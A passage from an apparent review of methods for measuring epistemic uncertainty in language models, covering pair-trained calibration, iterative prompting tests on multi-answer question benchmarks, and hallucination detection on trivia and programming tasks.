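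| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |

Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. A distance-aware network keeps dissimilar inputs apart in its internal representations.

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014 because its eight networks shared the same weakness and their predictions differed no more than before. Pair training didn't reduce accuracy, since the distance-aware pair-trained network and the ensemble both correctly classified 94.9% of the original images.

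The advantage was smaller in some variants. When Johnson and colleagues shuffled the pixels without splitting the classes, a crude baseline that treats all spread as epistemic had a calibration error of 0.051, compared with 0.056 for the standard pair-trained network and 0.029 for the distance-aware one. Shuffling adds only epistemic uncertainty, so the baseline's assumption was nearly true on that task. Johnson and colleagues ran each method only once on this variant.

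*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes an "epistemic calibration" error, which measures whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches the spread of a model's predictions around the truth. Hoarau tested a broad range of methods and found that they differed greatly on this measure even when their predictive performance was similar, much as they did on CIFAR-10H.

### Digits of π

The experiment closest to language models used requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi". Johnson and colleagues wrote a small grammar that produced random true replies, which might describe a digit as six, an even number, or a word spelled with three letters. They trained a 19-million-parameter model from scratch on pairs of these replies. Early digits appeared far more often in the training data than later ones, so the model learned the early digits and had to guess at many later ones. The researchers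 then drew 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked every reply against the true digit.

The model had not learned digit 2506, and its values of C for that digit are easy to check against common sense:

| Reply about digit 2506 | C | Share of the ten digits for which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.28 | 0.3 |
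| "That's an even number" | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.25 | 0.1 |

If the model has no idea what the digit is, C should be close to the share of digits for which the reply is true. This holds for three of these replies. C is higher for "six", so the model either leaned weakly towards six or was overconfident. On digit 236, which the model had learned was an eight, "That's eight" had a C of about 1.

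Across all replies, the hallucination rate at each level of C was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Using C to decide which replies to keep also allowed more replies at a lower hallucination rate than ranking them by probability, by average probability per token, or by how many of 10 or 120 sampled replies had the same meaning.

### When the ratio exceeds 1

A calibrated model never has a C above 1, but this model sometimes did. For digit 236, one sample was "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", a mistake the model rarely made. Its log-probability was −8.96 as a first reply and −18.56 as a second reply when the model could see the same reply already given, so C was about 15,000. For digit 2506, the malformed reply "That's spelled E two" had a C of 4,900.

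In these cases the model made an error in the first reply and did not repeat it in the second. A calibrated pair predictor can't do that, because it treats the first reply as true. But every first reply in training was true and well formed, so the model never had to learn how to respond to one that wasn't. This is an extreme form of the avoidance that appears in ordinary models.

A strict filter that keeps only replies with a small 1 − C also keeps the outliers, because an extremely large C makes 1 − C a large negative number. Most of these replies were wrong. Johnson and colleagues recommend filtering on the distance between C and 1 in either direction, which removes them. This fix is sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes a model that never produces such values.

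Smaller errors also matter. With β = 0.05, a reply passes only if C is between 0.95 and 1.05, so the two log-probabilities must agree to within about 0.05. On digit 236, "It's eight" passes with a C of 0.99. The equally true "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" fails with a C of 0.93, as does "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T", with a C of 1.2. These replies are only a few words long, and a paragraph has many more words over which small errors can add up.

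### Frozen Lake

The third experiment involved actions in a grid game called Frozen Lake. A player can walk around a lake to reach a goal or take a shortcut across it, but in each round one of the lake's nine squares is unsafe. Johnson and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model to imitate experts who always knew which square to avoid. The model could see the unsafe square only half the time.

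Ordinary imitation fails here because the experts often cross the lake and never fall in, so a model without the unsafe square's location learns to cross at random. The pair-trained model learned from two expert paths for the same lake. When the unsafe square was hidden, a path across the lake gave evidence about which squares were safe, which helped the model predict the other path. A crossing therefore had a low C, while a path around the lake did not.

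The researchers required C to be within 0.05 of 1. When the unsafe square was visible, the most probable path that passed still crossed the lake. When the square was hidden, the system rejected the crossings and took the longer route around the lake. It also occasionally rejected safe paths. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and give example paths, not failure rates.

The game also shows that a developer decides what counts as knowledge by choosing how to collect the pairs. Both expert paths came from a round with the same unsafe square, so the square's position counted as part of the question, even though the model couldn't always see it. In the same way, when two people are asked the time, the moment of asking is part of the question. A drawback is that if all the experts share a mistaken belief, the method treats it as the truth.

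### More than two answers

Two answers per input determine the average and variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not the rest of their distribution, so C = 0.8 can mean either that a fifth of the replies are false or that none are. Ahdritz and colleagues generalise pair training to k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent answers to the same input. A model is kth-order calibrated if its predicted distribution over snapshots matches the real one for each group. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and the method of Johnson and colleagues is the case k = 2.

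For yes-or-no outcomes, k answers are provably enough to recover the first k moments of the true probabilities, which are the averages of q, q², ..., qᵏ. A third answer would therefore, in principle, distinguish the two explanations of C = 0.8. If the true probability of "That is 7" is either 0.10 or zero, a model that has seen the reply twice should give it a probability of 0.100 the third time. If the true probability is either 0.12 or 0.04, the model should give it 0.112. The difference is small, so detecting it would require very accurate probabilities from the model.

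As the number of answers k grows, the model approaches what Ahdritz and colleagues call higher-order calibration, which means predicting the entire spread of true distributions in the group. A model with higher-order calibration gives an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equal to the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group, with no assumptions about the data. The model's distance from higher-order calibration shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. For a yes-or-no question, that distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.71 with two answers and 0.1 with a hundred. Two answers are enough if a developer measures uncertainty with the Brier entropy, which is based on squared probabilities, because this doesn't require the whole spread.

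They also show how to add the property to a finished model without retraining it. The developer sorts inputs into groups that get the same prediction, collects snapshots for each group, and replaces the model's prediction with the observed mixture. The amount of data needed depends on how many different snapshots are possible. To get within 0.1 of the right mixture with 95% certainty, their formula requires about 1,000 snapshots per group for yes-or-no questions when each snapshot contains two answers. With ten possible labels, it requires about 8,200 snapshots of two answers or about 13 million snapshots of ten answers. Free text has far too many possible answers for this approach, unless someone first reduces them to a short list. Their experiments were on image classification.

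### What stands in the way for large language models

The hardest requirement to meet is training data that pairs a question with two independent answers. Ordinary text rarely contains such pairs, and two web pages that took a claim from the same source are not independent. Some questions can be answered only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. Pairs are easier to get where an organisation pays people to label data or where experimenters can repeat a measurement. Foglia and colleagues had repeated measurements in mind when they tested the method on wind-tunnel data.

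Another source is a larger model. When developers train a small model to imitate a large one, they can sample as many answers as they like from the large one. But the large model's answer distribution then serves as the true one, so a C close to 1 would mean that the small model has matched its teacher, including the teacher's errors.

The other obstacle is calibration over whole sequences. With ten labels, Johnson and colleagues could build symmetry into the network and penalise the remaining violations. They could do neither for sequences, and instead placed the two replies one after the other. A reply's position affected its probability, and they had to pad all replies to the same length so that the second was not harder to predict than the first.

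Pair training also doesn't protect a model on unfamiliar inputs. In a small test with one numerical input and a yes-or-no outcome, the pair-trained model estimated its errors well within the range of its training data but was overconfident outside it. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining the method with others that detect unfamiliar inputs. This matters for language models because a developer would probably fine-tune on pairs for some set of questions, and users would then ask about other things. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model would still copy only when it doesn't know the answer to those other questions.

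The model that learned the digits of π had 19 million parameters and answered only one kind of question. LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the LLaMA models in the in-context learning test, is about 370 times as large. Johnson and colleagues expected the method to scale because collecting pairs for fine-tuning may be easier than applying other uncertainty methods to a large model, but left this to future work. The closest follow-ups applied the idea to images and physical measurements instead.

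## How does the test handle questions with many valid answers?

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues expected that when a model knows several valid answers to a question, suggesting an answer would not affect its response. The model would therefore score about 0, even if its entropy was high. If models behaved this way, the test would clearly beat semantic entropy on these questions.

Tomov and colleagues found that the test did not beat semantic entropy on questions with many valid answers. The two methods performed almost the same, and the test ranked the questions only a little better than guessing.

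### Estimating the true answers

Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires a true answer distribution for every question. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, had already collected questions with complete lists of right answers, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Tomov and colleagues started from that dataset and from AmbigQA, an older collection of questions with more than one plausible answer. They then estimated how often each answer should come up, in four steps:

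1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrites the question to ask for a single answer and picks out a keyword, such as "Apple" for a question about who founded Apple.
2. A search finds the passages of English Wikipedia that contain both the keyword and one of the listed answers. The index holds about 65 million passages, with an average length of about 65 words.
3. Gemma 3 12B reads each passage and judges whether it states the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple contains both terms but doesn't say that he founded the company.
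4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages becomes its true probability.

MAQA\*, the new version of MAQA, has 468 questions, and AmbigQA\* has 2,553. Both leave out any question with an answer that had no passages. The true distributions in MAQA\* have an average entropy of 1.11 nats, about the same as three equally likely answers. The average in AmbigQA\* is 0.64 nats, slightly less than for two equally likely answers.

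The method assumes that an ideal model would give a fact as an answer with the same frequency as the fact appears in a large body of text. Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training data, so a model with unlimited data should reproduce them. The developers have not published the real training data, so the researchers used Wikipedia because most developers train on it.

### Results on three datasets

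The comparison covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. The table gives concordance scores, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA, whose questions each have one right answer, serves as the comparison.

| Model | TriviaQA, entropy | TriviaQA, iterative prompting | MAQA\*, entropy | MAQA\*, iterative prompting | AmbigQA\*, entropy | AmbigQA\*, iterative prompting |
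|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

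On MAQA\*, the iterative prompting test scored between 0.53 and 0.60. With 468 questions, a method unrelated to epistemic uncertainty would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time, so Llama's result is barely distinguishable from chance. On AmbigQA\*, the test scored between 0.56 and 0.66, which is too high to be chance, but it still ranked at least a third of the pairs wrongly.

Semantic entropy did about as badly as iterative prompting. The two methods differ by at most 0.01 on both datasets whose questions have several answers, except for the base version of Gemma on MAQA\*, where iterative prompting leads by 0.05. As on TriviaQA, a steady rate of copying would explain why the scores are so close.

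Other kinds of method also scored lower on MAQA\* than on TriviaQA. An ensemble that measures disagreement among the three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA\*. Linear probes, trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from a model's activations, beat iterative prompting on MAQA\* for all six models, but scored only 0.57 to 0.65, even with the advantage of training on questions with known epistemic uncertainty.

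When Tomov and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the true distribution, every method did worse as that entropy rose. On the most open questions, many of the uncertainty scores were higher when the model was closer to the truth, the reverse of what they should be.

### Why one right answer makes the task easier

Two theorems in the same paper explain the good results on TriviaQA. When a question has one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives it. Theorem 3.1 uses this to turn high entropy into a guaranteed minimum error. Let α be the largest probability that any single answer can have if the entropy is at least δ. The right answer can't have more than α either, so

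KL(q‖p) ≥ −ln α.

To find α, note that a model with a given top probability has the most entropy when the other K − 1 answers share the rest equally. So α is the solution of

−α ln α − (1 − α) ln [(1 − α)/(K − 1)] = δ.

With ten possible answers and an entropy of 1 nat, α is 0.78 and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.25 nats. At an entropy of 2 nats, α falls to 0.40 and the minimum epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.93 nats.

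Theorem 3.2 limits how often a model with low entropy gives high probability to a wrong answer. If the entropy is at most δ, where δ is no more than ln 2, some answer has a probability of at least γ. Here γ is at least 1/2 and is chosen so that two answers with probabilities γ and 1 − γ have entropy δ. If the model's most likely answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most −ln γ. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln(1 − γ), which is large when δ is small.

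A model with a small average loss can't make many such large errors, because with one right answer per question the loss and the epistemic uncertainty are the same thing. Writing L for the average loss, the theorem states that

Pr(epistemic uncertainty ≤ −ln γ, given entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) · Pr(entropy ≤ δ)].

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.4 nats and an entropy of at most 0.5 on 60% of questions. Then γ is 0.80, and at least 59% of those questions have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.22 or less. If the entropy on the same 60% of questions is at most 0.1, γ is 0.98, and at least 83% of them have an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.02 or less. The guarantee gets stronger as the entropy on these questions falls, provided the model's average loss doesn't increase.

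Iterative prompting inherits the first guarantee because its score can't exceed the semantic entropy. A score of 1 nat implies an entropy of at least 1 nat, so Theorem 3.1 applies. It doesn't inherit the second guarantee, because a model that guesses evenly among ten answers and ignores the prompt scores 0, although its epistemic uncertainty is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. On questions with one right answer, the second round of prompts can therefore only weaken the link between the score and epistemic uncertainty. This fits the TriviaQA results, where iterative prompting tied with entropy for one model and did slightly worse for the other five.

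When a question has several right answers, both guarantees fail, because a good model has to spread its probability across those answers to match the true distribution. Entropy then need not track the model's error, so iterative prompting depends on whether the model's reaction to a suggestion tracks that error.

### What the benchmark counts as an error

The measure of epistemic uncertainty used here penalises two kinds of model, but the test was designed to detect only one of them. For example, four models might answer the fire triangle question, for which the true probabilities are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. As in the evaluation, an answer that a model never gives is assigned a probability of 0.01.

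| What the model does | Epistemic uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Iterative prompting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the true probabilities and ignores the suggestion | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Matches the true probabilities but repeats the suggestion 90% of the time | 0 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Splits evenly between heat and water and repeats the suggestion 90% of the time | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Always says heat | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

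If models behaved as the test's designers hoped, the well-informed model would ignore suggestions and the guessing model would copy them. The test would then correctly rank the guessing model as more uncertain, while entropy would rank it as less uncertain. But no version of the test could detect the epistemic uncertainty of the model that always says "heat". That model is never wrong, and most users would not call it ignorant. Its epistemic uncertainty is still nearly the same as that of the model that says "water" half the time, because it leaves out two of the three valid answers.

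Some of the test's errors on MAQA\* therefore come from models that vary their answers too little, a problem the test can't detect. This would also explain why scores are reversed on the most open questions. When the true distribution of answers is widely spread, a model with low entropy must be far from it.

The objection explains only part of the result. If the test had distinguished well-informed models from ones that were guessing, it should have beaten entropy by a wide margin on MAQA\*, because the answers to the average question there are about as spread out as three equally likely answers. It beat entropy by more than 0.01 on only one of the six models.

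### Answer collapse in instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which tend to behave like the model that always says heat. Tomov and colleagues found that these models had zero entropy on most questions, even when the true answers were spread out. Despite their additional training, their answer distributions were on average further from the true ones than those of base models from the same developers.

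If all ten sampled answers mean the same thing, the iterative prompting score is 0, whatever the model knows. Two such questions tie, and a concordance score normally counts a tie as half right, which pulls the result towards 0.5. The effect is visible even on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer. After instruction tuning, the concordance score for iterative prompting fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for Gemma and from 0.86 to 0.69 for Qwen, although it barely changed for Llama.

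The collapse may come partly from the sampling settings. The researchers used each model's defaults, as a typical user would, and defaults often exclude the less likely tokens. Sampling from the full distribution might produce more variety, but a test that needs special settings to produce any signal is less useful for checking the answers people receive.

### Larger models

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison on four sizes of the base Gemma 3 model. The "MI" column in its tables apparently shows how the iterative prompting results change with model size, although the main results use "MI" for the ensemble of three models. For the 12B model, the column contains 0.90, 0.60 and 0.66, which exactly match the iterative prompting results, while the ensemble scored 0.85, 0.51 and 0.58. The appendix also gives the prompt that inserts a possible answer under the heading of the "MI estimator".

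| Size of Gemma 3 | TriviaQA, entropy | TriviaQA, iterative prompting | MAQA\*, entropy | MAQA\*, iterative prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 12B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 27B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

As the model grows, both methods improve on TriviaQA and get worse on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues' explanation is that a small model often knows none of the valid answers and gives varied, arbitrary ones, so high entropy goes with ignorance even on open questions, while a larger model knows more of the answers, so the variation in its answers increasingly reflects the question. On AmbigQA\*, iterative prompting stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 at all four sizes.

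The table's best evidence that the test partly works as intended comes from the Gemma models, where its lead over entropy on MAQA\* grows from nothing at 1B to 0.05 at 12B and 27B. A separate check on the 12B model measured how well each method could distinguish questions with an epistemic uncertainty above 0.69 nats from the rest. Iterative prompting had an AUROC of 0.63, and entropy had 0.56. A larger Gemma model's reaction to a suggestion may therefore carry a little information about what it knows. The lead did not appear in the other two model families, and even in Gemma the test's score still fell with model size, though more slowly than entropy's.

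### How far to trust these results

Wikipedia counts are a debatable stand-in for the truth. An encyclopedia may mention Elsa more often than Anna for reasons unrelated to which name is the better answer, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge on such counts with unlimited data. They did find that models came closer to the counts on questions about frequently mentioned facts, which gives some support for using them.

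They also recomputed the true distributions from two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of the KL divergence) between Wikipedia and each alternative was 0.05 to 0.06 for MAQA\* and 0.07 to 0.09 for AmbigQA\*. They call these differences negligible in most cases. But if the figures are in nats, 0.05 is the divergence between an even split and an 80–20 split, so the sources disagree substantially on some questions.

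Replacing the counts hardly changed the outcome. With Gemma 3 12B, iterative prompting scored 0.59 on MAQA\* and 0.65 on AmbigQA\* with ground truth from RedPajama, and 0.58 and 0.61 with ground truth from the Pile. When the researchers treated the counts as noisy estimates instead of exact probabilities, the scores fell further, to 0.54 and 0.56 in the most cautious version. They took this as confirmation that the methods fail. But uncertainty about the ground truth lowers any method's score, so the benchmark may understate how well the test works. The comparison with entropy is safer because both methods are scored against the same labels.

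The test was a reimplementation that used 10 samples per question, while semantic entropy used 30. An answer that the model gives 20% of the time is missing from about 11% of sets of 10 samples, and the test ignores missing answers. More samples might help on questions with many valid answers. However, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a separate implementation that also predicted wrong answers poorly on AmbigQA, so the weak result is unlikely to be specific to one implementation.

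TriviaQA is also an imperfect comparison. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, but the benchmark treats every TriviaQA question as having one right answer. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap between the two kinds of question, since some of the errors on TriviaQA may come from its ambiguous questions.

### How other scores cope

Yang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different kind of question. Their dataset has 2,042 questions on world knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and they asked for all the answers at once. They used AUROC to measure how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

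On world knowledge, the average AUROC of entropy across six open models fell from 0.75 on questions with one answer to 0.68 on questions with several. Entropy here is the spread of a model's probabilities over the first token of each answer. As the number of valid answers grew, the probability of a correct answer's most likely token fell, but the total probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same. The models were dividing their probability among a few leading candidates, so entropy remained useful.

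Response consistency held up better. The researchers asked each question five times and measured how much the lists of answers overlapped. The average AUROC was 0.81 for questions with one answer and 0.79 for questions with several, although Qwen1.5 7B fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The average probably fell so little because asking for every answer removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty. The full list is the only right reply, so a model that knows all the answers should give roughly the same list each time, while a model that is guessing should not.

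This suggests a way to avoid the problem that iterative prompting was meant to solve, at least for questions with a short, definite list of answers. It doesn't extend to open-ended requests, such as asking for a good first line of a poem. On questions with several answers, response consistency had an average AUROC of 0.91 in mathematics but only 0.66 in common-sense reasoning.

*Why Don't You Know?* uses a more controlled design, with 539 sets of three questions derived from MAQA. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information needed to answer it. People checked the rewritten questions. The three versions share a subject, so differences between them are unlikely to come from the topic.

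The study tested 16 uncertainty scores, not including iterative prompting, on five models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. It evaluated each score with the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 for a random one.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
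|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores dropped by between 0.13 and 0.35 when questions had several right answers. The score based on the model's stated confidence dropped most on average, though it stayed competitive for GPT-4.1. Scores based on probability dropped because a correct answer gets a smaller share of the probability when it has more valid alternatives.

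A ratio of 0.43 is far from random, unlike the concordance scores on MAQA\*. The two studies measure different things. *Why Don't You Know?* marks a reply as correct if it matches any valid answer, so a model that always answers "heat" makes no errors, and low entropy correctly indicates this. Under the measure used by Tomov and colleagues, the same model is badly wrong. On questions with many valid answers, entropy is therefore somewhat less useful when the user wants one acceptable answer, and nearly useless when the user wants the model's probabilities to match the full range of answers.

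Instead of measuring variation, Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, sample ten replies, have a second model judge whether each is adequate, and use the share of adequate replies as the confidence score. Asked "What is a date?", a model may describe a fruit, a romantic meeting or a day of the month. The entropy of these replies is high, but all three are adequate, so the confidence score should be high too. This score beat semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts in tests on models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters from the older OPT family. Its weakness is that it depends on the judge. On AmbigQA, the judge had to rely on its own knowledge, so it could approve a mistake that it shared with the model.

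### Unclear questions are a different problem

The question "What is a date?" differs from the fire triangle question because the person asking probably has one meaning in mind. The same is true of an AmbigQA example that Staliūnaitė and colleagues discuss, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are plausible answers. The user could clarify either question in a few words, but no clarification would reduce the three components of the fire triangle to one.

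Iterative prompting has trouble with unclear questions even in principle. If the prompt gives "anagram" as a possible answer, that is evidence about which meaning the user intended, so a sensible model should become more likely to say "anagram" too. A model that starts evenly split between two words and always follows the hint scores 0.69 nats, although it knows both words and is unsure only which meaning the user intended. Two people who understood the user would also give matching answers. The score would indicate missing knowledge, when the right response would be to ask the user what they meant.

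In practice, the test's score may be too low rather than too high. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked for clarification. They tended to settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions they got wrong. A model that settles on one reading before any suggestion appears will have an iterative prompting score close to 0.

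Yang and colleagues saw a similar difference with Llama 3 8B. The AUROC of entropy fell from 0.81 on single-answer questions to 0.70 on multi-answer questions about world knowledge, but only from 0.79 to 0.76 between the same two types of question in AmbigQA. They attribute the smaller drop on AmbigQA to models choosing one interpretation of a question. Results based on AmbigQA therefore mix two effects, and MAQA\* is a better check of whether the test does what it was designed to do.

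The scores are also poor predictors of which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to predict AmbigQA's ambiguity labels from each score, using Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy and iterative prompting each had an AUROC of 0.54, while a classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.73.

Clarification methods usually generate several clearer rewordings of a question, have the model answer each, and treat differences between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead, because a model that lacks a fact may give the same guess to every rewording. They instead group the rewordings by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Averaged over three datasets, this detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for the best method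 that used answers, and it needed between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) instead have a second model read ten answers and explain why they disagree. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model may name Robert Borden in some replies and Arthur Meighen in others, noting each time that the office changed hands in July. The second model can infer that the question is underspecified and that the first model knows the facts. When the researchers clarified questions diagnosed as underspecified, the uncertainty dropped sharply, but it persisted on questions where the second model attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge.

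Iterative prompting was designed to distinguish missing knowledge from several valid answers, and neither method does this. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude fully specified questions with several valid answers. The fire triangle question has only one interpretation, so their score would be 0 whether the model knew the components or was guessing. Nan and colleagues attribute uncertainty to unclear questions, missing knowledge or both, so they have no category for a model that gives different answers because several are right.

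## How reliably does the test flag hallucinated answers?

Someone who asks for Greenland's national animal needs only one correct answer, even if several are valid, so most evaluations of uncertainty scores are less demanding than MAQA\*. They count any incorrect answer to a factual question as a hallucination and check whether the score is higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured*, argue for a narrower definition of hallucination that counts only confident errors. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe the Arctic fox" would not count. Of the hallucination papers they reviewed, 35% used such a definition. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had written these papers, and all but one agreed that hallucinations should be separated from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own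 work. The distinction matters for iterative prompting because the test can detect an error only if the model's answers vary.

### Guesses and confident errors

In an experiment in *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asked for truthful and accurate responses. If it gave that wrong answer in every sample, the iterative prompting score would be 0, as it is for any answer that never varies, and the test would miss the error. Semantic entropy also misses errors that are repeated in every sample. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples all contain the same wrong answer.

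A confident error can score 0 even if the model sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose a model outputs "Arctic fox" 95% of the time and "polar bear" 5% of the time, and always copies the answer in the prompt. The mutual information over both answers is 0.20 nats, but there is a 60% chance that all ten samples are "Arctic fox", giving a score of 0. If the model were evenly split between the two animals, ten samples would almost always include both.

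### How common are confident errors?

Simhi and colleagues looked for errors on questions that a model could answer. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions and wrong all six times on about 30%. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the figures were about 32% and 63%. On both datasets, few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

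The researchers then took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and asked them again with different instructions. Depending on the model, the dataset and the instructions, 4% to 14% of the answers were now wrong. To see how many of these errors were confident, the researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the cutoff that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as confident. Among instruction-tuned models, the share was 15% to 31% when measured by semantic entropy.

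These shares count only errors on questions the models knew. With everyday instructions, the models got at most about 11% of these questions wrong, so they made confident errors on less than 5% of them. The experiment leaves out questions that a model always got wrong, and some of those answers may also have been confident.

Kim and colleagues put TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and repeated each one with ten rewordings, several instructions and several sampling settings. If the model was wrong at first but right under any of these conditions, they treated the knowledge as accessible. They classed 62% of errors this way. In another 36%, the model gave a wrong answer every time without expressing any doubt.

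The 62% figure probably overestimates errors made despite knowing the answer, because a model that guesses so many times will sometimes be right by luck. In a larger set of 30 rewordings, Gemma answered the median question in this group correctly only 17% of the time, and Llama 13%.

The study also tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, none of which used iterative prompting. On average they missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the others. When the instructions allowed the model to say it didn't know, the persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the total, and the detectors missed half of those remaining. Results varied widely between detectors. "Confident" here describes the wording of the answer, so a model could state different wrong answers plainly in different samples. Iterative prompting might catch some of those errors.

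### Results on trivia questions

Few researchers outside the original group have run the test as a hallucination detector. Staliūnaitė and colleagues ran it on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B, versions of those two trained further to give more varied answers, and A²Search 7B, which was trained to recognise ambiguous questions. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict errors from each uncertainty score.

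On TriviaQA, the iterative prompting score predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC was 0.83 and 0.85 on two of the other models, but 0.54 and 0.55 on the remaining two, which is little better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all five models.

The two failures probably don't come from answer collapse, because a lack of variety in the samples would have hurt semantic entropy too. The first round of answers contained useful information that was missing from the second. This could happen if a model ignored every suggested answer, as DeepSeek 7B ignored its adviser, or if it reacted in ways unrelated to what it knew. Either way, a developer can't assume the test will work on a new model just because it worked on a similar one.

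### Results on computer programs

Sharma and David tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of 831 programming problems from competition websites. They used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and, on the easy problems only, Salesforce's codegen-6B-mono. Both models were already old in 2025 and performed poorly. On average, the OpenAI model's programs passed 47% of the test cases on easy problems and 25% on medium ones, while the Salesforce model's programs passed 15% on easy ones.

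For each problem, the researchers sampled five programs, computed an uncertainty score, and recorded the share of test cases that the model's top-ranked program passed. They then calculated the correlation between this share and the uncertainty score. If the score is useful, the correlation should be strongly negative, because uncertain answers should pass fewer tests. The adapted methods group programs by behaviour, while the original versions group them as ordinary text. Both use the length correction.

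| Score | GPT-3.5, easy | GPT-3.5, medium | CodeGen, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting, adapted | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.24 |
| Iterative prompting, original | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Model's probability for its top answer | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

None of the correlations for the original iterative prompting test was statistically significant. The adapted test's correlations were significant but weak. On easy GPT-3.5 problems, a straight-line relationship accounts for about 5% of the variation for the adapted test and 31% for semantic entropy, based on the squared correlations.

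Sharma and David suggest that the test did worse because the problems were unambiguous. Every correct program for a problem must behave the same way, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty for the test to remove. This explains why the test had no advantage, but not why it did so much worse. TriviaQA questions also have one right answer, and the gap on them was usually small.

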